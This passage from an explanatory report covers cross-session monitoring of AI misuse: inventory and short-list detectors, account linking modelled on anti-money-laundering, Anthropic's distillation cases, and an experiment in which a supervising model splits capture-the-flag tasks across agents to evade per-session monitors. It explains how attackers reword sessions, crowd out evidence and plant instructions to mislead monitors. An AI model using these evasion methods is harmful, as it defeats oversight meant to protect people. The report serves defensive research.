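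The defence also relies on harmful steps looking more suspicious, on average, than a user's other requests, which is doubtful for a well-divided plan. In DecompBench, the guard models labelled about 97 per cent of the steps harmless, and many such steps might never reach the top 30.

### The full log and a short list

A provider that keeps everything doesn't have to guess what will matter later. In April 2026, Azarafrooz compared this approach with keeping a short list, using CSTM-Bench, a test set built around the simulated attacks and agent policies described earlier. The set has 26 attacks mixed with harmless work and 28 entirely harmless histories. Half of the harmless histories are designed to resemble attacks. One example is a long run of routine approvals followed by one more approval request.

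Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each history in three ways, by reading each session separately, the full log in order, or a list of up to 50 messages. For the list, another model first wrote examples of requests that comply with the agent's policy. Software then converted the examples and each new message into embeddings, which are sequences of numbers that represent meaning. A message entered the list if it was further from the typical compliant request than 90 per cent of the examples were. This method needs a written policy but no catalogue of known attacks.

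In each of the original attacks, at least one session looked harmful by itself. Azarafrooz made a harder version by having Claude Opus 4.7 try up to six times to reword each of these sessions so that the single-session judge would pass it. The rewording had to preserve details that could connect the sessions, such as web addresses, file paths and tool names. The judge still flagged at least one session in 14 of the 26 attacks, so only the other 12 require a monitor to connect sessions.

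| What the model read | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | Caught when no session looked harmful (of 12) | False alarms on hard harmless cases (of 14) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Short list | 25 | 19 | 6 | 3 |

The short list did best on the reworded attacks, catching 19 of 26 compared with 13 for the full log. Most of that advantage came from the 14 attacks in which at least one session looked harmful, of which the short list caught 13 and the full log eight. Of the 12 attacks in which no session looked harmful, the short list caught six and the full log five. The short list therefore mainly kept the model from overlooking a suspicious session among many reassuring ones, and hardly helped it connect sessions that all looked innocent.

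Azarafrooz attributes the attacks missed using the full log to dilution, in which a few bad messages have too little influence on a verdict about a mostly harmless log. Lack of space doesn't explain the misses, because even the longest log took up less than 15 per cent of the model's context. A full log can also expose the monitor to attack, because fragments that look harmless in separate sessions can combine into an instruction telling the monitor to ignore what it has read.

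The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when memory runs out. The attack histories contain 22 to 40 messages, so a list with room for 50 never had to drop any for lack of space. The list's advantage must have come from the test for which messages enter it, the order of the messages, or the instructions to the model, which Azarafrooz adapted to the shorter input. A real user may send thousands of messages, and the list would then have to merge or drop some of them.

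These results are also weak evidence because the sample is small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for recall on the reworded attacks runs from about 54 to 86 per cent for the short list and from about 32 to 68 per cent for the full log. Azarafrooz says readers should treat every figure as directional. Claude models did all the judging and rewording, and nobody tuned the prompts.

Azarafrooz is the sole author and works for a security company with an interest in the result. The data are public, but the code is not. Azarafrooz also tested an undisclosed commercial system for choosing messages and left out its results. An independent test with several hundred attacks would be much better evidence for choosing a short list over a full log.

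### An inventory of what the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman built a detector called Magnet that keeps an inventory of attack components for each user instead of a selection of messages. Experts first break each known attack into components. After every session, a language model checks only the agent's outputs for each component, and Magnet records the results as a vector of ones (present) and zeros (absent). Magnet combines a user's vectors with a logical OR, so a component found in any session is marked one. It flags the user when the combined vector contains at least *k* of the *n* components of any attack.

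Suppose that a phishing kit has four components and the provider sets *k* at three. The record of one user might develop like this:

| Session | Login form | Password-reset email | Hosting instructions | Target's address | Inventory after the session |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 4, so Magnet flags the user |

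No session supplied more than two components, so a monitor that applied the same rule to each session separately would have missed this user. The second login form and the harmless session added nothing to the inventory, and filler like this can't remove components from it. The alert also lists the components the user has, which helps a reviewer more than a suspicion score alone.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, half of them successful attacks. A judge that read each session separately caught 44.6 per cent of the attacks, a detector that kept a list of 20 messages caught 72.0 per cent, and Magnet caught 75.0 per cent. Their figures imply that the two detectors with memory each caught about 50 more attacks than the judge did. They also imply about three false alarms for the judge, seven for the list and six for Magnet on the 168 other scenarios.

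The evidence that an inventory works better than a short list is much weaker, because Magnet caught only five more attacks and chance could easily explain that. The labels may also have favoured Magnet, because Isak and Dressman counted components both to decide whether an attack had succeeded and to detect it. A detector that looks for something else would be less likely to match those labels.

The false alarms also need careful interpretation, because the harmless half included failed attack attempts, and a provider might want an alert about some of those users.

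### Repetition and harmless traffic

Isak and Dressman also tested whether an attacker could crowd out evidence by repeating messages. They copied the messages of one session up to 25 times. The short list's recall was 59 per cent without copies and 64 to 71 per cent with five to 15 copies, but it fell to 44 per cent with 20. The list holds 20 messages, so 20 copies of one message can fill it, which probably explains the drop. Removing near-duplicate messages before ranking them should prevent much of this crowding.

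Magnet's recall varied between 62 and 73 per cent in the same test. Repetition should have no effect, because OR ignores a component that the user already has, so the variation presumably comes from the model that fills in the vectors. This 11-point range is larger than the three-point difference between Magnet and the short list in the main comparison.

Isak and Dressman are inconsistent about harmless traffic. They write in their introduction that harmless sessions weaken the short list, but when they added such sessions to the attacks, all the detectors were about equally robust. The test result is more credible, partly because the short list selects messages that resemble descriptions of known attacks, so most harmless messages would never displace the important ones. The buffer of recent requests doesn't select messages this way, so harmless messages can displace important ones there.

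However, this test added harmless sessions only to attacks. An extra session can add a component to Magnet's inventory but can't remove one, so recall was unlikely to drop much. The greater risk is that Magnet would flag innocent users with long histories, and the test did not measure how many.

### How good an inventory could be

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes an ideal monitor that has exact information about what each answer supplies and which answers reach the same person. It withholds only the answer that would complete an attack. In theory, this stops every attack without refusing any harmless request.

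That result depends on the experiment's assumption that harmless users never collect all the components of an attack, but a real web developer might well do so. The ideal monitor can also identify who receives every answer, which a provider can't do when an attacker uses accounts that the provider can't link.

Sun and colleagues also show why a single component is weak evidence. Their tasks require 365 pieces of program code, and they used language models to generate 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Their number therefore doesn't measure how often real users ask for such code. But the requests show that people can have many innocent reasons to ask for the same piece, so a monitor has to rely on the combination of pieces.

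### What it costs never to forget

A harmless user's inventory also grows over time, as in the earlier three-part example. Suppose an attack has six components and a harmless user has a 20 per cent chance of obtaining each one in any month, independently of the others. After *m* months, the chance of having any given component is *p* = 1 − 0.8ᵐ. The chance of having exactly *j* of the six is C(6, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)⁶⁻ʲ, where C(6, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* components from six. Adding these chances for *j* = 4, 5 and 6 gives the share of harmless users whom a threshold of four would flag.

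| Length of record | At least 4 of 6 | At least 5 of 6 | All 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 1.7% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 2 months | 12.9% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 32.2% | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| 6 months | 81.1% | 50.5% | 16.1% |
| 12 months | 99.4% | 94.1% | 65.2% |

Extending the record from one month to two raises the share of harmless users flagged from 1.7 to 12.9 per cent. After a year, a threshold of four components would flag nearly everyone. Requiring all six delays these false flags but lets an attacker avoid detection by getting the last component elsewhere.

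The 20 per cent is invented, and many components would be much rarer. But a lower rate only slows the growth in false flags. At 5 per cent a month, a threshold of four flags fewer than one harmless user in 10,000 after a month, but 27 per cent after a year. A provider that tests its monitor on one month of traffic would therefore see almost no sign of the problem.

Mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose the model wrongly marks 1 per cent of absent components as present in each session. After 100 sessions, each component has a 63 per cent chance of being on the record of a user who never obtained any. If the errors are independent, 61 per cent of such users would have at least four of the six components on record. Before acting on an inventory, the provider should therefore have a second model or a person check the sessions behind each component, which requires keeping the text of those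 sessions.

### Letting entries expire

The simplest remedy is to clear the inventory regularly. Using the same invented figure of 20 per cent, a provider that clears it every month and requires four components would flag about 19 per cent of harmless users at least once in a year, instead of 99.4 per cent. If it required five, it would flag about 2 per cent.

An attacker can exploit the same rule. If the threshold is four components, they can obtain three just before the inventory is cleared and three just after. They then have all six within days, although neither month's record contains more than three.

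A better method is to store the date the user last obtained each component, instead of a one or a zero. The monitor can then count the components obtained in the past 30 days, or in the past year for a more dangerous attack. The whole record no longer disappears on a fixed date, and each component can expire when it stops being useful to an attacker, as with the stolen passwords discussed earlier. A date takes up hardly more space than a one, though it reveals somewhat more about the user.

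Letting old records expire still doesn't help a provider distinguish a slow attacker from a busy innocent user. If the parts of an attack stay useful for years, an attacker can wait between them for longer than any provider could tolerably keep records. For most attacks, a provider may reasonably accept that risk to flag far fewer innocent people.

### Giving components different weights

Isak and Dressman weight all components equally when they score attacks and leave better weights to future work. Equal weights are hard to defend when some components are far more common than others. One can infer little about a user from a login form, but much more from a copy of a particular bank's login page.

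One standard way to set a component's weight is to divide the share of attackers who obtain it by the share of harmless users who do, and take the logarithm. Suppose that 90 per cent of phishing attackers and 20 per cent of harmless users obtain a login form in a month. The ratio is 4.5, which gives a weight of 2.2 with logarithms to base 2. If 60 per cent of attackers but only 1 per cent of harmless users obtain a copy of a named company's page, the ratio is 60 and the weight is 5.9, almost three times that of the form.

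The weights have to change with the length of the record. If 20 per cent of harmless users obtained a login form each month, 93 per cent would have obtained one within a year. Nearly all attackers would have one too, so the form's weight would fall to about zero. A provider that used monthly weights for a yearly record would greatly overstate the evidence against long-standing customers.

A provider can estimate from its own traffic how often ordinary users obtain each component, because attackers are too rare to affect the figure much. It knows far less about attackers and would have to rely on test attacks and the few campaigns it has caught. Adding up the weights assumes that the components are independent among ordinary users and among attackers, which is untrue for the web developer discussed earlier. The monitor should therefore give components that serve a single project a combined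 weight smaller than the sum of their separate weights.

### Attacks that are not on the list

An inventory covers only listed attacks, so Isak and Dressman compare their method to signature-based detection, which matches threats against a catalogue of known ones. They tested it only on two attacks they had broken down themselves, the phishing kit and the incendiary device, so the 75 per cent recall does not measure how well the method detects unfamiliar attacks.

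Adding attacks to the list widens its coverage but also causes more harmless users to be flagged. If each attack's rule flagged 1.7 per cent of harmless users and the rules were independent, 20 rules together would flag 29 per cent. Many attacks share components, so the rules would often flag the same people, making the total lower. Even so, a provider should measure false positives for the whole list each time it adds an attack.

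Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, search past requests instead of using the list. When a new request arrives, software finds related ones in a bank of earlier requests, and a language model judges them all together. An ordinary search finds requests about similar subjects, but the steps of a plan may be about different subjects. In their example, questions about ticket security features, home printing, photos for online listings and resale sites may together serve a plan to sell fake concert tickets. Liao and colleagues trained a small search model to group requests by goal instead.

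With Qwen3-8B as the judge, recall was 52.1 per cent when the search returned one earlier request, 66.1 per cent with three and 74.1 per cent with five. Precision stayed between 91 and 93 per cent, but it would fall in real traffic, where harmful plans are rarer. The search also used a bank made up only of divided tasks, so every request had related ones to find.

Liao and colleagues then hid the divided tasks among 50,000 requests from real ChatGPT users. The top search result belonged to the same task 95.7 per cent of the time. When they added, for each request, five look-alikes from other tasks, the figure fell to 77.2 per cent. With the most interference, the five search models put a request from the right task first for only 51 to 62 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 88 to 96 per cent of harmless ones.

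A wrong match can harm an innocent user as well as hide an attacker. Liao and colleagues warn that the judge may combine unrelated requests into a harmful plan that nobody had. Their bank covers all of a provider's users, so the judge could assess someone partly on a stranger's questions. Searching only the user's own history would keep strangers' questions out, but Liao and colleagues did not test how well it works.

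A search also requires the provider to keep the text of old requests, whereas an inventory needs only dates or yes-or-no answers. A provider could use both, keeping a long-lived inventory for the most dangerous known attacks and searching the last few weeks of each user's requests for any other attacks. This combination would still miss an unfamiliar plan spread over many months.

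## Following links between accounts and between companies

A record of one user is little help if an attacker spreads the plan over several accounts. The monitor then has to work out which accounts belong together. Banks do this with network analysis, which treats accounts as points (nodes) connected by lines (edges). An edge can represent a money transfer or a shared detail, such as a phone number.

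### The shapes investigators look for

Launderers pass money through several accounts to hide where it came from, and the transfers tend to form recognisable shapes. These shapes are hard to detect when a bank examines one transaction at a time, as van den Beukel and Rožanec note in *Tide* (2026). *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes eight of them for AMLworld, a simulated economy built at IBM. The table lists five, along with innocent customers who might produce the same shape.

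| Shape | How the money moves | Who else might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | One account pays several others | An employer on payday |
| Fan-in | Several accounts pay one | A landlord collecting rent |
| Gather-scatter | One account collects from several and then pays several | A wholesaler |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays several, which all pay the same final account | A farm whose workers rent rooms in one hostel |
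| Cycle | The money returns to the account it started from | Companies in one group that lend to each other |

In AMLworld, the launderer controls every account in the shape, sometimes through shell companies. But in the largest AMLworld dataset with a low crime rate, only about a fifth of the laundering transactions belong to one of the eight shapes. The rest look like ordinary business, such as a criminal paying wages or buying supplies, so a bank that looked only for the shapes would miss most of the laundering.

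### A group that stands out although no account does

Suppose a cleaning firm pays five people $1,900 each on Friday, and by Monday each of them has sent $1,800 to the same property company. Within three days, $9,000 of the $9,500 that left the firm has reached a single account, and the five people in between have each kept $100. None of the seven accounts is unusual on its own, because the firm looks like an employer, the five people look like tenants, and the property company looks like a landlord.

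Software can find this group by listing everyone the firm paid and everyone who then paid the property company, and picking out the names on both lists. Here, five names are on both. If each worker had chosen independently among 1,000 equally popular landlords, the chance of all five choosing the same one would be 1 in 1,000⁴, or one in a trillion. But real workers don't choose independently. The firm may house its staff in the property company's building, so a reviewer would have to find out whether anyone lives there.

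Now suppose the seven accounts are at seven different banks. The firm's bank records a fan-out, the property company's bank records a fan-in, and each worker's bank records a wage arriving and rent leaving. According to *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), the banks at both ends of a payment record its amount, time and direction, but neither knows what else the other bank's customer does. So the firm's bank knows that the firm paid five people at other banks, but not that all five paid the same property company.

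### Gains from better models

Software can use links in two main ways. It can count the shapes that links form around each transaction and add the counts to a table, which a standard classifier then processes row by row. It can also use a graph neural network, which starts with numbers describing each account and repeatedly updates them using the numbers of neighbouring accounts. After two rounds, the property company's numbers would reflect the cleaning firm's, because the firm is two payments away.

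Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, compared such models on an AMLworld dataset of about five million transactions, of which 0.1 per cent were laundering. They measured how well precision held up as recall rose; guessing would score about 0.1 per cent. XGBoost, a standard classifier, scored 38.5 per cent, and a plain graph network scored 34.2 per cent. Another graph network of similar size scored 64.9 per cent. It also passed information backwards along payments and recorded each payment's position among the others at the same account. The two networks had different training objectives, which may explain some of the improvement.

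Much of the benefit seems to come from the links rather than the neural network. When Altman and colleagues gave XGBoost counts of cycles and other shapes on a version of the same dataset, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 63.2 per cent. The best network in the later study reached 68.4 per cent, though the two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison. Classifiers that used only the details of single transactions also lost the most accuracy on *TransXion* (2026), a simulated dataset designed to be more realistic.

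Using a graph network doesn't guarantee good results. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026), one graph network had an F1 score of 0.20, hardly better than XGBoost's 0.15, while another reached 0.56 on the same data.

*TRACK* (Lim, Tae and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that did better than several graph networks without passing information around the network. It processes each of an account's transactions separately and keeps the strongest signals before judging the account. Averaging the transactions first can hide a suspicious one, much as a long log can hide a few bad messages. Among models trained on the same kind of labels, this one came first on all five datasets, including a real settlement network between banks.

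However, Lim and colleagues labelled an account suspicious if it had at least one flagged transaction, which favours a model that looks for single bad transactions. The results don't show that the model would catch the cleaning firm, where no single transaction stands out. The model also received some history of the account at the other end of each payment, so it used links between accounts, but only one step away.

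### Gains from pooling data

Better models and shared data are often introduced together, so it is easy to attribute the gains from one to the other. Three simulations help to separate their effects.

AMLworld includes many banks, so Altman and colleagues could test what the 30 busiest would gain from each other's data. They first trained a separate classifier for each bank on its own transactions, then trained a single classifier of the same type on all the banks' transactions combined.

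The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, ran the other two. *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses at 29 institutions in six countries, with money-laundering networks hidden among them. *Project Hertha*, a 2025 experiment with the Bank of England, simulated a year of payments in one country, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 2,000 laundering schemes. In Hertha, the operator of the payment system calculated a risk score for each account, which the banks could use alongside their own data.

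| Simulation and measure | Fixed rules, own data | Trained model, own data | Trained model, shared data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BIS, Aurora: launderers found | up to 25% | more than double | about 80% |
| BIS, Hertha: illicit accounts found | not tested | 44% | 49% |
| Altman and colleagues, medium dataset: average F1 | not tested | 4.9% | 20.8% |
| Altman and colleagues, large dataset: average F1 | not tested | 8.7% | 22.1% |

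Aurora reports that combining shared data with better models can find three times as many launderers as fixed rules. Even without sharing, trained models found more than twice as many as the rules. False alarms fell by up to 80 per cent with sharing and by about 40 per cent without it. Simpler models gained little from the shared data, but the graph neural network gained a lot.

Hertha better shows what sharing adds for a bank that already has a good model. When the banks used the operator's scores, they found 12 per cent more illicit accounts while flagging the same number of accounts. The gain was 26 per cent for types of scheme missing from the training data. It was also larger for schemes that passed through many accounts than for those using cash or a few large transfers. BIS reports a similar overall gain in average precision, from 0.44 to 0.50, but a chart in the same document gives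 the banks' starting figure as 0.48, which would make the gain about 4 per cent.

The gains in AMLworld were much larger, probably because the banks did so badly alone. Part of these gains came from training on more examples. In the datasets with more crime, banks that shared a model but not their network of transactions generally improved, though less than banks that shared both.

All three results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how launderers behave. In Aurora, for example, every laundering scheme ended within 14 days. All the institutions in Aurora also had complete data in the same format. BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2* is meant to bring the findings closer to real use.

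In Hertha, the payment system's model found 39 per cent of the illicit accounts after training on known laundering cases. Models that only looked for unusual accounts found 6 per cent, and 92 to 95 per cent of their alerts were wrong. AI providers have few confirmed campaigns to learn from, so a monitor that looks for unusual groups of accounts could mostly flag harmless ones.

### Edges between agents' accounts

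An AI provider can link accounts that share a card, device or network address, that act at the same times, or that pass files to each other. These links substitute for payments between users, which the provider doesn't have.

A shared detail is stronger evidence when few accounts have it. Two accounts that use the same payment card are probably connected, but 20,000 accounts on a university's network form almost 200 million pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. A provider should therefore give common details less weight, or ignore any that more than a few dozen accounts share.

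Links can also connect strangers through a chain of other people. Suppose Ben shares a company card with a colleague, the colleague shares a home computer with her daughter, and the daughter uses her university's network. If the provider groups everyone connected by any chain, Ben's group will include 20,000 people at the university. Requiring two independent links, such as a card and a device, before merging accounts would prevent most of these mistakes. But it would also miss an attacker who bought separate cards and left only one link between the accounts.

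Timing can reveal that one program is running several accounts. If two people each send ten requests a day at random minutes, their requests will fall in the same minute about once a fortnight (10 × 10 ÷ 1,440 is 0.07 times a day). Two accounts that coincide eight times a day almost certainly follow a common schedule. They may still belong to unrelated people, because many automated jobs start exactly on the hour. An attacker can also add random delays, but this slows the campaign.

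The closest equivalent to a transfer of money is a file that one account's agent produces and another's receives. Suppose one agent compiles a list of a company's staff. A second account uploads the list and has its agent draft a notice about expiring passwords, and a third uploads the draft and has its agent send it out. Each agent did one ordinary task, as in the cleaning firm example, but the two files connect the accounts and show the order of the tasks.

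The provider can detect such transfers without keeping the files by storing a hash of each one, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes. The provider would have to leave out popular templates and public datasets, which thousands of unrelated people upload. Colleagues also routinely share files, so a link shows that accounts worked together but not that they did anything wrong. An attacker can break the link by changing a single character, because this changes the hash completely. To recognise the altered file, the monitor has to compare the files' contents.

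### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has described how it links accounts, mainly in cases of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly doing it with Claude, collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

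Many of the requests looked harmless individually. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found accounts with shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic also used network addresses and request metadata to attribute the three campaigns, and in some cases other companies had observed the same actors. Moonshot was harder to detect because it used several types of account.

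In September, Anthropic described further campaigns, including the largest so far. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), people affiliated with Alibaba sent nearly three million requests a day at the peak, from more than 3,500 accounts. One of their two main pools contained nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and internet connections that appeared to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to the other. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts and act against all of them together.

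These campaigns show that a provider can connect thousands of accounts even when their owner tries to keep them apart. They are weaker evidence that a provider can detect decomposed plans, which can be far smaller. Alibaba's accounts averaged roughly 850 requests each on the busiest day, so there was plenty of repetition to find. A seven-step plan spread over seven accounts might leave one request in each. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in accusing its competitors, and it doesn't report how many accounts it linked by mistake or how many campaigns it missed.

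The September cases also show how linking can go wrong. Distillers often reach Claude through proxy services, which resell access using many fake accounts. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A monitor that treated the pool as one entity would have combined the work of three companies.

Ordinary users can end up in such a group without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. A monitor that combined everything those accounts obtained would find the same chance combinations as in a reseller's account. The monitor should therefore treat common control of accounts as a reason to look for a shared plan, and then check whether the pieces fit together.

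Theft can also link an innocent customer to an attack. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use a model on the company's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records would have linked the attacks to the payment card and contract of the company whose key was stolen.

### When the plan is divided between companies

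An attacker can combine several companies' models to complete a task that one of them would refuse, as the experiment with pairs of safe models showed. Anthropic's September cases include two real operations that used models from several companies.

One was a network of dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were fake. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, posing as people who wanted to meet the users. Another company's small model gave suggested replies to paid workers, who handled tasks such as video calls, and an image model produced profile pictures. According to Anthropic, Claude's instructions looked like ordinary role play, and neither the deception nor the charges to users were apparent in any single exchange. Anthropic told the other companies what it had found.

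In the other case, the Chinese developer Zhipu had another American company's leading model solve security puzzles and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Each American company's logs therefore contained only part of the operation.

AI companies have a problem here that banks don't. Both banks in a transfer have a record of it, but when a user copies an answer from one company's model into another's, neither company knows that it moved. To find the connection, the companies have to match something else, such as an email address, a website the attacker controls or the hash of a file.

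### How banks share information

Banks have tried several ways of sharing information about customers.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b), United States, since 2001 | Financial institutions that have notified FinCEN | Information about suspected laundering or terrorist financing |
| COSMIC, Singapore, since 2024 | Six large banks at launch, on a platform run by the central bank | Information about business customers who show enough warning signs |
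| Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, founded in 2020 | Five banks | Payments of business customers in general, with their identities replaced by codes |

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from lawsuits over information they share with each other, if they follow its rules. Sharing is voluntary, and they must keep the information secure and use it only for purposes such as reporting a suspicion or deciding whether to keep an account open. In the cleaning firm example, the firm's bank could ask the workers' banks where the money went, but only after it had become suspicious.

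COSMIC is more structured. A bank can ask another bank about a customer, volunteer information or place an alert on the platform, depending on how serious the warning signs are. At first it covered three risks in business banking: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A bank isn't supposed to drop a customer based only on information from the platform. It has to make its own assessment and give the customer a chance to explain.

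The Dutch banks went further by pooling payments before they suspected anyone. This let them find a scatter-gather shape across several banks even if none of them had noticed anything. The Dutch data protection authority objected to plans to broaden the legal basis for joint monitoring, warning of mass surveillance. In 2024, the European Union adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from July 2027. It allows banks to share information in partnerships, but mainly about higher-risk customers. The banks concluded that their joint monitoring could not continue in its existing form and scaled it back in 2024.

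The Dutch approach is the most relevant to decomposed plans and the hardest to justify. Section 314(b) and COSMIC work best when at least one bank already has a reason for suspicion. A well-divided plan may give no company such a reason. Pooling everyone's records could reveal the plan, but nearly all the records would belong to innocent people.

### What AI companies share now

AI companies mostly share information about cases they have already found, which is closest to section 314(b). In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, partners also supply some of the leads the company's investigators follow. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to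 share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

Section 314(b) covers financial institutions, so AI companies can't rely on its protection from lawsuits. Anthropic's disclosures don't cover how quickly warnings reach other companies or how often they lead to a ban. Information did pass between companies in the dating-app case, but by then Anthropic had already recognised the operation from its own evidence.

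### Privacy

The main privacy objection is that sharing exposes many innocent people to find a few attackers. It is more serious for AI companies than for banks, because a conversation with an agent usually reveals much more than a payment does. A shared database of such conversations would also attract thieves and governments.

One reply is to protect the data with encryption and similar methods, which BIS tested in Aurora. It first tried homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, but the encrypted transactions took up too much memory. It then encrypted only people's identities and added random noise to the transactions. With data pooled across all six countries, the best model still found about 75 per cent of launderers, compared with about 80 per cent without protection.

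The loss may not be as small for AI companies. An amount of money is still roughly right after noise is added, but a sentence can't be blurred in the same way and stay useful. Companies could add noise to a list of yes-or-no answers about which components a user has obtained, though this would make some entries false. The protected data are also not truly anonymous, because, as BIS points out, someone with the right key or enough outside information may still be able to identify the people concerned.

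Another approach is federated learning, in which institutions train a model together without sharing their data. In Aurora, the version in which all data stayed within each institution had about 40 per cent fewer false alarms than fixed rules, the same reduction as a graph network that each institution trained alone. Federated learning also missed parts of the laundering networks, because no institution could follow the money beyond its own accounts. *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) describes a compromise in which institutions also exchange some information about their graphs, which requires more communication between them.

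AI companies could avoid most of this by sharing much less. A company with good evidence of a campaign can tell the others which websites and file hashes were involved, without sending any conversations. Email addresses need more care. Replacing an address with its hash offers little protection, because anyone with a list of real addresses can calculate their hashes and look for a match. Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. BIS lists it as promising but did not test it.

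Companies that share only what they know about detected campaigns protect privacy much better than companies that pool their data, but they can't find a plan that none of them has noticed. That tradeoff seems reasonable for most kinds of misuse. For the few kinds that could kill many people, the case is stronger for letting companies compare short records of dangerous components before anyone is under suspicion, with a legal basis and outside supervision.

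### Competition and shared mistakes

Competition law makes companies cautious about exchanging information with competitors. Lists of customers can reveal who buys what, and an agreement to refuse certain customers may amount to an illegal boycott. In the distillation cases, the companies accused of misuse are competitors, so an industry list of banned accounts could be used to keep out rivals who had done nothing wrong.

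Defenders of sharing can point to computer security, where companies have long exchanged information about attacks. In 2014, the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of such information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. This precedent is good support for sharing the address of a server used in an attack, but weaker support for sharing a judgement about a customer, which is closer to a blacklist. Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by leaving out prices and sales, sending evidence instead of a recommendation to ban, and each deciding separately how to respond.

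Letting each company decide for itself whom to ban also protects innocent users, because one company's mistake doesn't cut them off from the others. Suppose five companies each wrongly flag one harmless user in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If every company automatically bans anyone another has flagged, a harmless person who uses all five has about a 0.5 per cent chance of losing access to all of them, which is five times the chance of being wrongly flagged by a given company.

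Hertha gives another reason not to adopt other companies' flags automatically. The banks did worse when they relied entirely on the payment system's risk scores than when they used their own monitoring. They did best when they used the scores as one input and learned from past investigations when to trust them. For AI companies, this means telling the sender whether a warning was correct, so that both companies can learn which kinds of warning deserve attention.

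## Grouping accounts by the content of their work

An attacker who uses a separate card, device and network address for every account leaves no shared identifiers to link the accounts. But the accounts still serve one goal, so their requests may be about the same subjects. A monitor can group similar requests from many accounts and check each group for a harmful plan.

Researchers tried a similar idea on image classifiers. An attacker may send slightly altered pictures one after another until the classifier mislabels one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes keeping past queries and searching them for such a series. A key measure of this defense's success is how many accounts the attacker has to open.

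### An attack without shared identifiers

In May 2026, Brown and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents. They first built the attack described earlier, in which a supervising model has the overall goal and assigns narrow tasks to agents under separate accounts. A monitor that checks one session at a time caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

The goals were capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises that involve finding a secret string hidden in a practice system. The fairly weak model gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten hard tasks by itself. When it gave jobs to ten agents running GPT-5.2, it solved 37 per cent with the jobs disguised and 40 per cent without the disguise, so hiding the goal made little difference. Using 20 agents lowered the rate to 20 per cent. GLM-5, a much stronger supervisor, solved 90 per cent of the tasks alone, 90 per cent with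 disguised help from GPT-5.2 and all of them with undisguised help. An attacker who already has such a model therefore has little to gain from GPT-5.2, and in this test the disguise cancelled that gain.

### From one request to an alert

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built for this attack handles each request in five steps.

1. A model gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Software turns the request into an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers.
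3. The software compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster and assigns the request to the nearest one. A cluster is a group of similar requests, and its centre is the average of their embeddings.
4. The cluster stores its most suspicious requests, along with the sessions they came from.
5. If the request or its cluster has gathered enough suspicious evidence, a second language model reads the stored requests together, most suspicious first, and decides whether to refuse the new one.

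A common way to compare two embeddings is to scale each to length 1, multiply them number by number and add up the products. For example, the two-number embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.96, which means they are very similar, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) score 0. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Suppose one account requests a list of the programs running on a server, a second requests information about known flaws in one of those programs, and a third requests code to test one of the flaws. The scores might be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, all too low for a refusal. But all three requests concern the same software, so they may fall into the same cluster, and the second model can read them as one sequence.

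Under its instructions, that model must first check whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and give repeated offensive steps much more weight if they come from different sessions. It should not refuse a request merely for mentioning vulnerabilities or a security competition. It must also ignore any instructions in the stored requests, because an attacker may have written them.

### Why comparing with centres is cheaper

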